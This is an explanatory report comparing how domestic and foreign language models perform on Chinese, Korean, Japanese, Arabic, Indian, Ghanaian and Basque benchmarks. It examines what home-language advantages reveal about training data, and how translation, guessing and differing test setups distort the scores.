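Chinese is the only language here in which domestic models compete for first place on general tests. This was not yet true in 2023, when GPT-4 was the only model to get more than 60% right on *C-Eval* (Huang, Bai et al., 2023), a set of Chinese exam questions in 52 subjects. By late 2024 the gap had almost closed on factual questions. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li et al., 2024) contains 3,000 short questions with a single answer each. OpenAI's o1-preview got 63.8% right, and Doubao-pro-32k, from the Chinese company ByteDance, got 61.9%. Chinese models did better than OpenAI's on the questions about Chinese culture, while o1-preview was stronger in science.

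Three 2025 tests from the University of Hong Kong's business school cover reasoning. The first, *大语言模型推理能力榜* by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, gave models text-only problems in Chinese. Doubao 1.5 Pro came first overall with its reasoning mode on, and GPT-5 came second. OpenAI's o3 was best at basic logic and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at reasoning about situations, but Doubao won overall by being good at both.

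In the text test, the team ran GPT-5 in automatic mode, in which the system sets how much it reasons. This setting can affect the score. In the second test, on problems that combine text and images, the HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* gave GPT-5 a score of 91 with reasoning on and 85 in automatic mode. Doubao 1.5 Pro, with reasoning on, also scored 85. Doubao might not have placed first in the text test if GPT-5 had been run with reasoning on.

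The Chinese models fell well behind on the third test, which used olympiad problems. In *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues graded solutions for correctness, logical coherence and originality of method, and combined the three into one score.

| Model | Correctness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 48 | 48 |
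| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 44 |
| o3 | 36 | 39 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 30 | 33 |
| Qwen 3, reasoning (Chinese) | 29 | 28 |
| Step R1-V-Mini (Chinese) | 26 | 28 |

The best Chinese models were 20 points behind GPT-5 but much closer to Claude 4 Opus, which led Qwen 3 by only one point on correctness alone. In 2025, Chinese models were near the frontier on ordinary reasoning problems, but on the hardest ones, how close they were depended on which foreign flagship they were compared with. All the models in the olympiad and image tests had come out by mid-September 2025, according to the HKU Business School, so the results are more than a year old.

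According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by only 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies. This figure is not specific to performance in Chinese.

Chinese developers' models are also strong in languages other than Chinese. Qwen was the best open-weight model on the Swallow team's five Japanese tasks, and GLM and DeepSeek models beat every Korean model at searching the Korean web. Their results in Chinese therefore probably reflect general ability more than a home advantage. Their lead on Chinese culture in *Chinese SimpleQA* is better evidence of a home advantage, because they beat a model that was stronger elsewhere.

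### Arabic, Indian languages and Polish

In early 2024, GPT-4 outscored domestic models in Arabic, as it did in Korean. Koto, Li and colleagues (2024) built *ArabicMMLU* from 14,575 school and professional exam questions set in Arabic-speaking countries. GPT-4 got 72.5% right, and Jais, the highest-scoring model built for Arabic, got 62.3%. The gap of about 10 points is larger than the 6.6 points between GPT-4 and HyperCLOVA X on KMMLU in the same year. Commercial and domestic developers have both released several generations of models since, so the figures are useful mainly as an early baseline for Arabic models.

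The gap was far wider for Indian languages. *MILU* (Verma, Khan et al., 2024) tested models in 11 Indian languages on exam questions, many of them about local history, law, arts and festivals. GPT-4o came first with 74%. Models fine-tuned for particular Indian languages scored little better than random guessing and did worse than general multilingual models. This suggests that training on local text does not automatically produce local knowledge. The Indian models probably did poorly because they were small adaptations of weak base models and lacked the general ability needed to show any local knowledge on an exam.

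OpenAI's *IndQA* (2025) has 2,278 questions on Indian culture in 12 languages, written by local experts. GPT-5 scored 34.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.3%. OpenAI kept only questions that its own best models had mostly failed, so these low scores don't show that closed models know little about India. This selection could also put GPT-5 at a disadvantage against Gemini.

*Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (Dadas, Grębowiec et al., 2025) introduces a 600-question test of Polish history, geography, traditions, arts, grammar and vocabulary, which domestic models should be good at. The Polish models Bielik and PLLuM beat some foreign open-weight models many times their size but scored below the leading closed models. This resembles the Japanese result on JamC-QA, except that the Polish comparison also includes closed models.

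### Languages without a strong domestic model

Many languages have no domestic flagship model to compare, so closed models lead by default. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, none of them Ghanaian, on translation between English and 43 languages of Ghana. Only one of these languages, Twi, had been in a major multilingual translation test before.

The team used Bible verses, because the Bible was the only text available in all 43 languages, and gave every model the same instruction with no examples. It marked the translations with two automatic scores. BLEU compares sequences of one to four words with a reference translation:

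$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and $B$ is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the reference is "In the beginning God created the heavens and the earth" and the model's translation is "At first God made heaven and earth". The meaning is right, but the two share no two-word sequence, so $p_2$ is zero and the sentence would score zero if scored by itself. The other score, chrF, compares short runs of characters, so "heaven" partly matches "heavens".

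| Model | Type | BLEU | chrF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed, fast tier | 24.60 | 29.16 | 26.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 22.46 | 27.28 | 24.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 21.15 | 25.24 | 23.20 |
| Kimi K2 | Chinese, open-weight | 16.48 | 25.25 | 20.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Chinese, open-weight | 13.72 | 24.87 | 19.29 |

The closed models took the first three places, but much of their lead depends on BLEU. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 have nearly the same chrF score, so GPT-4.1's advantage comes entirely from matching the reference word for word. That could reflect better translation, or it could mean that a model had memorized these Bible translations in training, a possibility Moore and colleagues acknowledge. The scores by language also give some reason for caution. Siwu had the highest average across all models, 25.7, though it has few speakers and little presence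 online, while Twi, which has far more text, averaged 21.8.

Even the leading models' scores varied so much from one language to another that a good average is weak evidence of quality in any particular language, and the team concluded that no model was ready for general use in translating Ghanaian languages. A hospital in Ghana can't fall back, as a Japanese or Korean hospital might, on a domestic model that is weaker overall but handles the local language well. It has to test the foreign model on its own language and its own kind of text, since results on Bible verses are a poor guide to performance on medical conversations.

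### The languages side by side

The table compares the best closed foreign model with the best domestic one where the same test covered both. The Korean row combines the two exam sets that Hong and colleagues built. Gaps in different rows are in different units, so only their direction and rough size are comparable.

| Language | Test and date | Best closed foreign model | Best domestic model |
|---|---|---|---|
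| Korean | Technical and professional exams, 2025 | o1, 79.6% | EXAONE 4.0, 70.1% |
| Japanese | Bar exam, 2025 (Cao and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.1, 0.861 | Llama 3.3 Swallow, 0.731 |
| Japanese | Conversation, February 2026 (Swallow Project) | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.906 | GPT-OSS Swallow, 0.916 |
| Chinese | Short factual questions, 2024 (He and colleagues) | o1-preview, 63.8% | Doubao-pro-32k, 61.9% |
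| Chinese | Text and images, 2025 (HKU Business School) | GPT-5, 91 | Doubao 1.5 Pro, 85 |
| Chinese | Olympiad problems, 2025 (Jiang and colleagues) | GPT-5, 48 | Qwen 3, 28 |
| Arabic | School and professional exams, 2024 (Koto and colleagues) | GPT-4, 72.5% | Jais, 62.3% |
| Indian languages | Exams, 2024 (Verma and colleagues) | GPT-4o, 74% | Little above chance |
| Ghanaian languages | Bible translation, 2026 (Moore and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 26.9 | None tested |

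The kind of test explains much of the variation within a language. Chinese models were close to the best foreign ones on short factual questions but far behind on olympiad problems. Reasoning is the skill that transfers most easily from English in foreign flagship models. Okazaki, in *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築*, describes how the Swallow team fine-tuned a model only on English science and maths problems with worked reasoning. Its score on Japanese maths problems rose from 75.8% to 85.9%. Factual knowledge, such as which film a line comes from, doesn't transfer in this way. A vendor could therefore make the same Japanese model look strong or weak against GPT-5 by choosing factual or reasoning questions.

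Differences between countries depend more on how much training developers have the resources to do. The Swallow team works on two machines that it shares with other users, one with 960 Nvidia processors and one with 6,128. It doesn't train its models from scratch, and for GPT-OSS Swallow it trained a finished OpenAI model on another 400 billion tokens. This raised the 120-billion-parameter model's score on JamC-QA by 11.4 points, but it still ranked with a fast-tier closed model, not a flagship. LLM-jp-4 was trained from scratch on about 11.7 trillion tokens and performed at the level of small foreign models. Its larger version has only 32 billion parameters, so more text alone probably wouldn't have made it competitive with GPT-5. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of compute, since the developers also differ in data, methods and experience.

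A shortage of text does not hold Japanese models back. ABCI reports that the national institute NICT had collected 22.9 terabytes of Japanese text from about 38 billion web pages and used part of it to train a model with 208 billion parameters. But usable text is scarcer. The Swallow team started with 11.6 billion pages and kept 69 million, about 0.6%, after removing duplicates and poor-quality text.

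Training text is scarce for most Ghanaian languages. Moore and colleagues cite an earlier study of a widely used word dataset built from Wikipedia, which had a Twi vocabulary of 935 words. This shortage would limit a Ghanaian developer, but it also limits Google and Anthropic. A local team that collected new text could improve on their scores without matching their models' general ability.

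## What a home-language advantage says about training data

Developers seldom publish their training text, so people often infer what was in it from test scores. Son and colleagues did this with HyperCLOVA X. Its score fell less than the other models' on Korea-specific questions, and they concluded that Korean pretraining matters for such questions. The argument has three steps:

1. A domestic model does better on local questions than its general ability predicts.
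2. Nothing except its training text explains this.
3. Its developer therefore used more local text, or better local text, than the other developers did.

The first step is easy to confirm for some models. *Kanana* (2025), a report on an earlier generation of Kakao's models, gives scores on MMLU (English exams), KMMLU and HAE-RAE Bench, a set of 1,538 questions about Korean language and culture.

| Base model | Training tokens | MMLU | KMMLU | HAE-RAE |
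|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana 32.5B | 3.2 trillion | 77.68% | 62.10% | 90.47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18 trillion | 83.10% | 63.15% | 75.16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 trillion | 78.93% | 53.00% | 76.35% |
| Kanana 9.8B | 3.2 trillion | 67.61% | 50.57% | 84.97% |

The larger Kanana trails Qwen2.5 in English and is about level with it on KMMLU, but leads by 15 points on HAE-RAE. The smaller Kanana beats a Llama model seven times its size on HAE-RAE. General ability can't explain that lead, because the smaller Kanana is 11 points behind in English. Most of Kanana's advantage doesn't show up on KMMLU because only about a fifth of the questions require knowledge of Korea.

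The second step is harder, because local scores have several other possible causes. The domestic model may read Korean better, or its training data may have included the test questions. A foreign model may also have lost some of its Korean after pretraining. Llama 2 70B's KMMLU score fell by 5.8 points when Meta turned it into a chat model. Son and colleagues suspect that developers choose their fine-tuning data more carefully than their pretraining text and leave out other languages.

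The third step doesn't define "more." If a tenth of Kanana's training text were Korean, that would be 320 billion tokens, which Alibaba could have matched with less than 2% of Qwen2.5's training text. The HAE-RAE scores don't show whether Kakao used more Korean text in total, made Korean a larger share of the training text, or used better Korean text.

### The same questions in two languages

Zhang and colleagues designed *The Masked Advantage*, a June 2026 study, to separate command of a language from local knowledge. They tested 79 models, counting each size and each base or chat version separately, on multiple-choice questions in 13 languages. The general set had 2,058 culturally agnostic questions from Global MMLU. The local questions came from native benchmarks, and native speakers checked that they required local knowledge. Korean had 1,000 local questions, all from KMMLU, but Japanese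 had only 73 and Polish only 75. The models answered both sets in the local language and in English.

General facts are the same in both languages, so a model that does worse on general questions in Korean than in English presumably has weaker Korean. If the drop is smaller on questions about Korea, something must be making up for the weaker Korean. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to local knowledge that the model can reach more easily in Korean.

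They couldn't compare raw accuracy, because one set of questions might be harder than the other. They used the Rasch model from educational testing instead, which gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit lower. In the study, each language model has four abilities, one for each combination of question set and language. Each question has the same difficulty in both languages. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers, and the team then computes three gaps:

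$$\text{GlobalGap} = \theta_{\text{general, local language}} - \theta_{\text{general, English}}$$

$$\text{LocalGap} = \theta_{\text{local, local language}} - \theta_{\text{local, English}}$$

$$\text{KnowledgeGap} = \text{LocalGap} - \text{GlobalGap}$$

Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, show how this works. Their average GlobalGap is −1.22. A model that has a 50% chance of answering a general question in English would therefore have only a 23% chance in Telugu or Nepali. On local questions, the average LocalGap is −0.27, so the same 50% would fall only to 43%. The KnowledgeGap is

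$$-0.27 - (-1.22) = 0.95$$

These models still answer questions about Nepal better in English than in Nepali, but the gap is much smaller than for questions about anatomy. The "masked advantage" in the title is the benefit of asking about Nepal in Nepali, which the models' weak Nepali hides.

The GlobalGap was negative for every model in every language, averaging −0.79. The LocalGap varied and was highest for Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42). The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases.

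The closed models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered local questions better in the local language than in English for most of the languages tested. Because these American models also have a positive KnowledgeGap, it is harder to infer anything about training from a positive gap in a domestic model. Only a larger gap in domestic models than in foreign ones would suggest a difference in training.

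Zhang and colleagues did find larger gaps in three regions:

| Models | Language | KnowledgeGap, home models | KnowledgeGap, other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Chinese | Chinese | 1.44 | 0.74 |
| 2 from the United Arab Emirates | Arabic | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 French | French | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 2 European | French, Polish, Dutch, Greek | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The LocalGap was also larger for the home models, by 0.79 for Chinese, 0.94 for Arabic and 0.32 for French. The European models, which cover many languages, had no advantage in KnowledgeGap. This is consistent with the advantage coming from concentrating on one language, but two models are too few to tell. The study included no models from Korean developers, so it can't show whether they have the same advantage.

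#### Does translation leave difficulty unchanged?

The calculation depends on each question being equally hard in both languages. But the general questions were written in English and translated into the local language, while the local questions were written in the local language and translated into English. Meaning lost in either translation would raise the KnowledgeGap.

Suppose translation makes every question 0.3 units harder. The general questions are then 0.3 harder in Korean, which lowers the GlobalGap by 0.3, and the local questions are 0.3 harder in English, which raises the LocalGap by 0.3. The KnowledgeGap therefore rises by 0.6 even if the model has no extra local knowledge. For comparison, the average KnowledgeGap for the group of languages that includes Korean is 0.68.

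Zhang and colleagues guarded against this only for the local questions. Claude Sonnet 4 translated those questions into English, and native speakers rated every translation. The raters found serious errors in 0.9% of the Korean questions and 7.0% of the Nepali ones, and the team dropped every question without the top rating. For the general questions, the team relied on Global MMLU's translations. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) documents four kinds of error in MMLU translations from Global MMLU and an older project, Okapi. It also shows that translating a question and its options separately can give the answer away, because the right option may be the only one that matches the question's grammatical gender.

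A translation that raters approve can still be harder for a model than the original. The model may have learned a Korean regulation by its Korean name and not recognise a correct English translation of that name. A human rater who knows what the question means might not notice the problem.

Errors in a test can also create most of an apparent language gap. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. The scoring program read the French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Fixing such number-format errors raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2.

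Some translation errors were subtle, such as a German problem in which "every second glass costs only 60%" had become "every further glass costs only 60%". The corrected gap may be slightly too small, because the team at Google kept revising failed questions until models could solve them. Zhang and colleagues' questions are answered with a letter, so number formats don't affect them, but mistranslation could.

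The differences between home and foreign models are more reliable than the 98% figure. All the models received the same translations, so a loss that affects them equally cancels out in a comparison between Chinese models and others. The Chinese models' extra 0.70 is therefore better evidence about training than their full KnowledgeGap of 1.44.

#### Guessing, scoring and the amount of text

Guessing can also inflate the KnowledgeGap, because the Rasch model has no term for guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of the general questions and 50% of the local ones in English. Switching to the local language lowers its ability by one unit on both sets, so it knows 77% and 27%. If it guesses among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy falls from 92.5% to 82.6% on the general questions and from 62.5% to 45.2% on the local ones. On the Rasch scale, these are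 drops of about 0.95 and 0.70, which give a KnowledgeGap of 0.25 even though the model has no local advantage. Zhang and colleagues excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set, but that doesn't fully remove the effect.

This may help explain why the KnowledgeGap was 0.95 for Telugu and Nepali but 0.77 for the group containing Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French. If local text produced the gap, one would expect it to be larger for languages with more text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that targeted regional training matters more than corpus size. Poor translations and guessing could produce the same pattern, because both are likely to be more common where models know the language poorly.

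The team also used likelihood scoring for open-weight models and generative scoring for closed ones. It scored each model the same way in both languages, so comparing one model's scores across the two languages is fairly safe, but comparing the size of the language gap between closed and open-weight models is less safe.

### Why local text is not enough

A higher score in a language doesn't always mean that a model was trained on more text in that language. The largest version of Polyglot-Ko, with 12.8 billion parameters, was trained only on Korean text. It scored 29.26% on KMMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while Llama 2 70B scored 40.28%. Son and colleagues put the share of Korean in Llama 2's training text at 0.06%, or about 1.2 billion tokens. Polyglot-Ko was trained on at least 167 billion, roughly 140 times as many.

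The main difference was the total amount of training. A common estimate of the number of calculations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. This gives about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ for Llama 2 70B. If the largest Polyglot-Ko learned from 167 billion tokens, the low end of the family's range, its figure is about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, or one sixty-fifth as much. Skills that Llama 2 had learned mostly from English evidently helped it with Korean exams.

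Size accounts for much of the gap. Llama 2 13B, which is only slightly larger than Polyglot-Ko, scored only 31.26%, although its training took about twelve times as much computation. In the humanities and social sciences, Polyglot-Ko scored slightly higher, with 27.08% against 26.26%, but both scores are so close to chance that the difference means little.

Son and colleagues don't report Polyglot-Ko's score on the Korea-specific questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model failed to learn about Korea from Korean text. A small base model may also know a fact but be unable to choose the letter of the correct answer.

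Some evidence counts against this last explanation. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) fine-tuned several models to answer real questions from a Korean search service in their own words, without access to documents. Polyglot still made up many answers, as did Llama 2 13B and Gemma. The paper attributes Llama 2's and Gemma's errors to too little Korean text, but that can't explain Polyglot's. As with the fine-tuned Indian models, local text seems to improve scores only when the model is also generally capable.

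### Adding local text to an existing model

The clearest way to measure the effect of local text is to test a model, train it further on local text and test it again. *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) did this with Latxa, a family of models made by training Llama 2 further on Basque text, mostly news. The test has 4,756 trivia questions, about half on Basque culture and half on general topics. One local question asks for the birthplace of Julian Retegi, a champion of Basque pelota. A general one asks who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Professionals translated all the questions from the original Basque into English. Each question has three options, so guessing gives 33%.

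These are the scores when the team asked the questions in English:

| Model | Basque culture, before | Basque culture, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.54% | 47.72% | 64.34% | 53.26% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.61% | 56.60% | 70.36% | 67.47% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.15% | 62.61% | 77.68% | 73.62% |

The largest model gained 13.5 points on Basque culture and lost 4.1 on general topics. The questions were in English, so the gain must come from facts the model learned from the Basque text and could use in English, not from better Basque. Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation, since searches for the exact wording of some test questions found nothing online.

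Testing only in Basque would have hidden this. In Basque, the 70B model improved from 37.39% to 64.85% on local questions, but also from 54.22% to 72.24% on general ones, because it had learned to read Basque. Those gains combine language and knowledge, whereas the English test isolates the change in knowledge.

GPT-4 Turbo still outscored Latxa on questions about Basque culture in both languages, despite Latxa's training on local text. It scored 72.17% in English and 69.46% in Basque. A domestic developer can therefore add a lot of local knowledge to a model and still trail a closed model on questions about the developer's own culture.

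#### What Latxa shows about the KnowledgeGap

BertaQA also allows a rough check of Zhang and colleagues' measure. Both sets of questions were translated in the same direction, so translation losses should largely cancel. The calculation below uses the log-odds of each accuracy, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, in place of a fitted Rasch ability.

| Model | LocalGap | GlobalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | −0.48 | −1.08 | 0.60 |
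| Latxa 70B | +0.10 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.13 | −0.29 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.09 |

The KnowledgeGap is still positive for all four models, but for the two closed ones it is far below the averages of 0.68 to 0.95 that Zhang and colleagues report for their groups of languages. One would expect a smaller gap here if translation had inflated the earlier figures, but this comparison doesn't prove that it did, because the models, questions and language are also different.

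Latxa's KnowledgeGap is also much smaller than Llama 2's, although Latxa answers questions about Basque culture far more accurately. Guessing inflates Llama 2's figure, since its local score in Basque is close to chance. But Latxa's gap is also small because much of what it learned carries over to English. The KnowledgeGap therefore measures how much asking in the local language helps, rather than how much local text a model was trained on.

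Zhang and colleagues also tested models adapted to a particular language. Two Greek models, Llama-Krikri and Meltemi, and a small version of the Polish model Bielik had KnowledgeGaps 0.32 to 0.44 higher than the average general model in the same language. PersianMind and the Arabic model AceGPT-v2 were 0.16 below that average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adaptation mainly improved these two models' Persian and Arabic and added little knowledge. Alternatively, the two models could have gained knowledge that they can use equally well in English. Comparing them with the models they were built on would help settle this, but the study compares them only with the average.

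#### Japanese: more text, more local knowledge

The Latxa results don't show whether the gain grows with the amount of local text. Evidence on this comes from Japan, where developers have adapted many models. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes the first Swallow models, which were made by adding Japanese entries to Llama 2's vocabulary and training the model further on mostly Japanese text.

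*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 base models on 19 Japanese and English tests. The models included later Swallow versions, the foreign models that Japanese developers had adapted, and Japanese models trained from scratch. English and Japanese scores were strongly correlated in several subjects, at 0.91 for academic exams, 0.94 for school maths and 0.98 for programming. Models that were good at these subjects in English didn't need much Japanese text to be good at them in Japanese.

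Questions about Japan and translation from English into Japanese differed from the other tasks. Principal component analysis looks for a few underlying factors that account for most of the differences between models. Here, a general factor explained 65% of the variation across all the tests. A separate factor explained another 15% and mainly affected these two kinds of task.

For each model, the team multiplied the number of parameters by the number of Japanese training tokens to estimate how much computation had gone into Japanese. The logarithm of this estimate correlated at 0.78 with the Japanese factor. The English equivalent correlated at only 0.16 with that factor, but at 0.92 with the general one. This is the best support for the inference's third step, because it links local knowledge specifically to local text. But it is only a correlation across 25 models, whose developers may also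 have differed in how well they chose their text.

The Japanese results also show that high scores on questions about Japan are much stronger evidence of Japanese training text than high scores on Japanese maths problems, which are hardly evidence at all.

#### What adaptation costs

The smallest Latxa model lost 11 points on general questions, while the other two lost 3 to 4. Korean experiments suggest that developers can avoid part of such losses. In *HanjaBridge* (2025), ordinary continued pretraining on Korean lowered a model's average on English tests from 0.698 to 0.650. The paper's method, which adds Chinese characters to help the model tell apart the meanings of ambiguous Korean words, lowered it only to 0.679. The method also uses distillation, which seems to explain most of the smaller drop, since distillation alone did almost as well.

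Many published comparisons change too many things at once to isolate the effect of local text. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how AI Singapore adapted two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models to Southeast Asian languages. On SEA-HELM, a test suite for these languages, the smaller model improved from 46.06 to 51.57 and the larger one from 49.30 to 63.44. But the developers also added reasoning problems, code and parallel translations to the training text, then fine-tuned the models and used distillation. Any of these changes could have raised the scores.

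The Greek model Llama-Krikri raises the same problem. *Krikri* (Roussis, Voukoutis et al., 2025) reports that the model outperformed comparable models in maths, programming and following instructions as well as in Greek. Its chat version was also fine-tuned in several stages, partly on text written by other models. Greek text is unlikely to have improved its programming, so at least some of the improvement probably came from elsewhere.

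### New words and the age of the text

Korean tests of newly coined words can show how recent a model's Korean training text is. If a word first appeared in 2024, it can't be in the training data of a model whose data ended in 2023, so the model can only work out the meaning from the word's parts. This is easy for 호캉스 (*hokangseu*), a holiday spent at a hotel, which combines "hotel" with "vacance", French for holiday. It is harder for 갑분싸 (*gapbunssa*), a sudden awkward silence, which keeps only one syllable from each of three words.

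For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 such words and dated their first known use. They asked 21 models to define the words without any context, and a model judge compared the answers with reference definitions. They split each model's scores at its training cutoff, the date when its training data ended. Where the developer hadn't published a cutoff, they used the model's release month, marked here with an asterisk.

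| Model | Cutoff | Words from before cutoff | Words from after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 64.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | 51.2% | 21.2% |
| HyperCLOVA X 003 | January 2024* | 35.1% | 7.4% |
| Solar Pro 4 | February 2026 | 30.0% | 1.2% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | August 2024* | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 22.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | June 2024* | 6.5% | 0.8% |
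| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025* | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Every model in the table did much worse on words from after its cutoff, as expected if it learned the older words from its training text. Among models with similar cutoffs, the Korean ones had a home-language advantage. HyperCLOVA X 003 defined 35.1% of the older words, while GPT-4o defined only 22.1%. EXAONE 3.0 defined more than three times as many as Qwen2, a model of about the same size. Naver and LG probably used more recent Korean text, or more of the informal Korean text in which new words appear.

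This advantage doesn't extend to the strongest closed models. Gemini 3 Flash did best by a wide margin, so its training text must have contained a good deal of recent Korean, even if Korean was only a small share of the total. Better reasoning may also have helped it work out meanings, since it scored 25.8% on words from after its training cutoff, far higher than any Korean model's score on such words.

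A low score does not necessarily mean that a model's training data lacked the relevant text. EXAONE 4.0 defined only 1.2% of the older words, although the smaller and older EXAONE 3.5 had defined 18.4%. LG is unlikely to have removed nearly all recent Korean from the training text. EXAONE 4.0 may instead have declined to answer more often, since the scoring counts a refusal as wrong. When it also received a sentence containing the word, it defined 29.2%.

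A published cutoff can also make a model's Korean look more recent than it is. In a closer analysis of five models, each could define only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year, probably because people take time to adopt new words and write about them. A model with a December 2024 cutoff was trained on about four years of writing about a word from 2020, but only a few months of writing about one from 2024.

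The other new-word test shows how hard it is to separate recency from rarity. For *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), lexicographers collected 1,785 words that first appeared in Korean online news between 2020 and 2024. Nine models defined the words, and Gemini graded the definitions out of 10. GPT-5.4 scored 7.49, Upstage's Solar Pro 3 6.68, EXAONE 4.0 6.07 and Qwen3.5-9B 5.58. Scores were lower for newer words, even though most of the models came out after most of the words had appeared. Lee and colleagues conclude that training cutoffs alone don't explain the low scores and that the words' rarity in the training data may contribute.

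Korean models did not always outscore foreign ones on recent Korean words. Another Korean model, Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B, had the lowest score, 3.50, though it was also one of the oldest in the test. Llama 3.1 8B, an American model that was newer but slightly smaller, scored 5.19.

### Knowledge, language and values

Developers often say they have "localised" a model, which can mean three things, each detected by different tests. Suppose a Korean user asks whether to move an elderly parent into a nursing home. A model with local knowledge can explain which costs Korean insurance covers. A model with good local language and style writes natural Korean and uses respectful forms for the parent. A model with local values weighs children's duties to their parents as many Koreans would.

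| What the developer localised | Tests that can detect it | Tests that mostly miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | HAE-RAE Bench, the Korea-specific part of KMMLU, the culture questions in CLIcK, JamC-QA, the local half of BertaQA | Translated exams, maths, logic puzzles |
| Language and style | KoBALT, KoGEM, the language questions in CLIcK, translation into the local language | Most exams, which require only a letter |
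| Values | KorNAT, KoBBQ | Nearly all of the above |

The inference from a home-language advantage to training text is strongest for knowledge, where both Latxa and the Japanese comparison support it. A developer can hardly teach a model thousands of local facts without text that contains them. But the text doesn't have to be in the local language, since a model could learn about Korean law from English articles.

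The evidence on language skills is mixed. Saito and colleagues found that translation into Japanese improved with the amount of Japanese training text, just as knowledge of Japan did. But Korean training gave little advantage in one KoNeoBench task, identifying the words that a new word was made from. EXAONE 4.0 scored 24.1 out of 100, Qwen3.5-9B 23.6 and GPT-5.4 50.0. General ability seems to matter more for breaking words into their parts, while natural writing may depend more on training on a lot of text in the language.

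Values are the hardest to trace to training text. KorNAT has 10,000 questions on Korean social values and common knowledge. A developer can change how a model answers such questions by fine-tuning it, without adding much local text. Saito and colleagues left bias and safety tests out of their comparison because, they say, developers should deal with these matters after pretraining. They also warn that models trained on Japanese text are likely to absorb its prejudices. A KorNAT score could therefore reflect either pretraining or fine-tuning.

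Claims about a model's values, including the Digital Agency's claim for Japanese models, therefore need separate evidence. A high score on JamC-QA would show knowledge of Japanese culture, but a model with that knowledge could still give advice that most Japanese people would find strange.

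## Testing every model under the same conditions

Conclusions about a model's training data or local knowledge rest on its scores, and a score depends partly on who ran the test. Two Korean companies demonstrated this without meaning to. In the reports on their own models, LG and Kakao both tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Evaluation Standards*, compared the figures from LG AI Research's *EXAONE 3.5* (2024) with those from Kakao's *Kanana*:

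| Test | Qwen, tested by LG | Qwen, tested by Kakao | Gemma, tested by LG | Gemma, tested by Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU | 62.10% | 59.37% | 53.80% | 49.98% |
| MMLU (English exams) | 81.40% | 84.40% | 74.80% | 78.01% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 92.00% | 95.30% | 84.20% | 91.05% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 89.00% | 82.32% | 79.30% | 70.12% |
| MBPP (coding) | 88.90% | 71.96% | 80.70% | 70.90% |

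The coding rows exaggerate the problem. Kakao's table labels these tests HumanEval+ and MBPP+, stricter versions that run each program on many more test cases, so much of the 17-point gap on MBPP probably comes from using a different test. The 2.7-point gap on KMMLU is a better example, and it is still large enough to matter because Kakao's flagship led Qwen by only 4.8 points in Kakao's own test.

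Both foreign models scored higher in Kakao's tests than in the other company's on MMLU and school maths, and lower on the other three benchmarks. Neither company consistently reported lower scores for its rivals, so the gaps seem to come from differences in how the two companies test.

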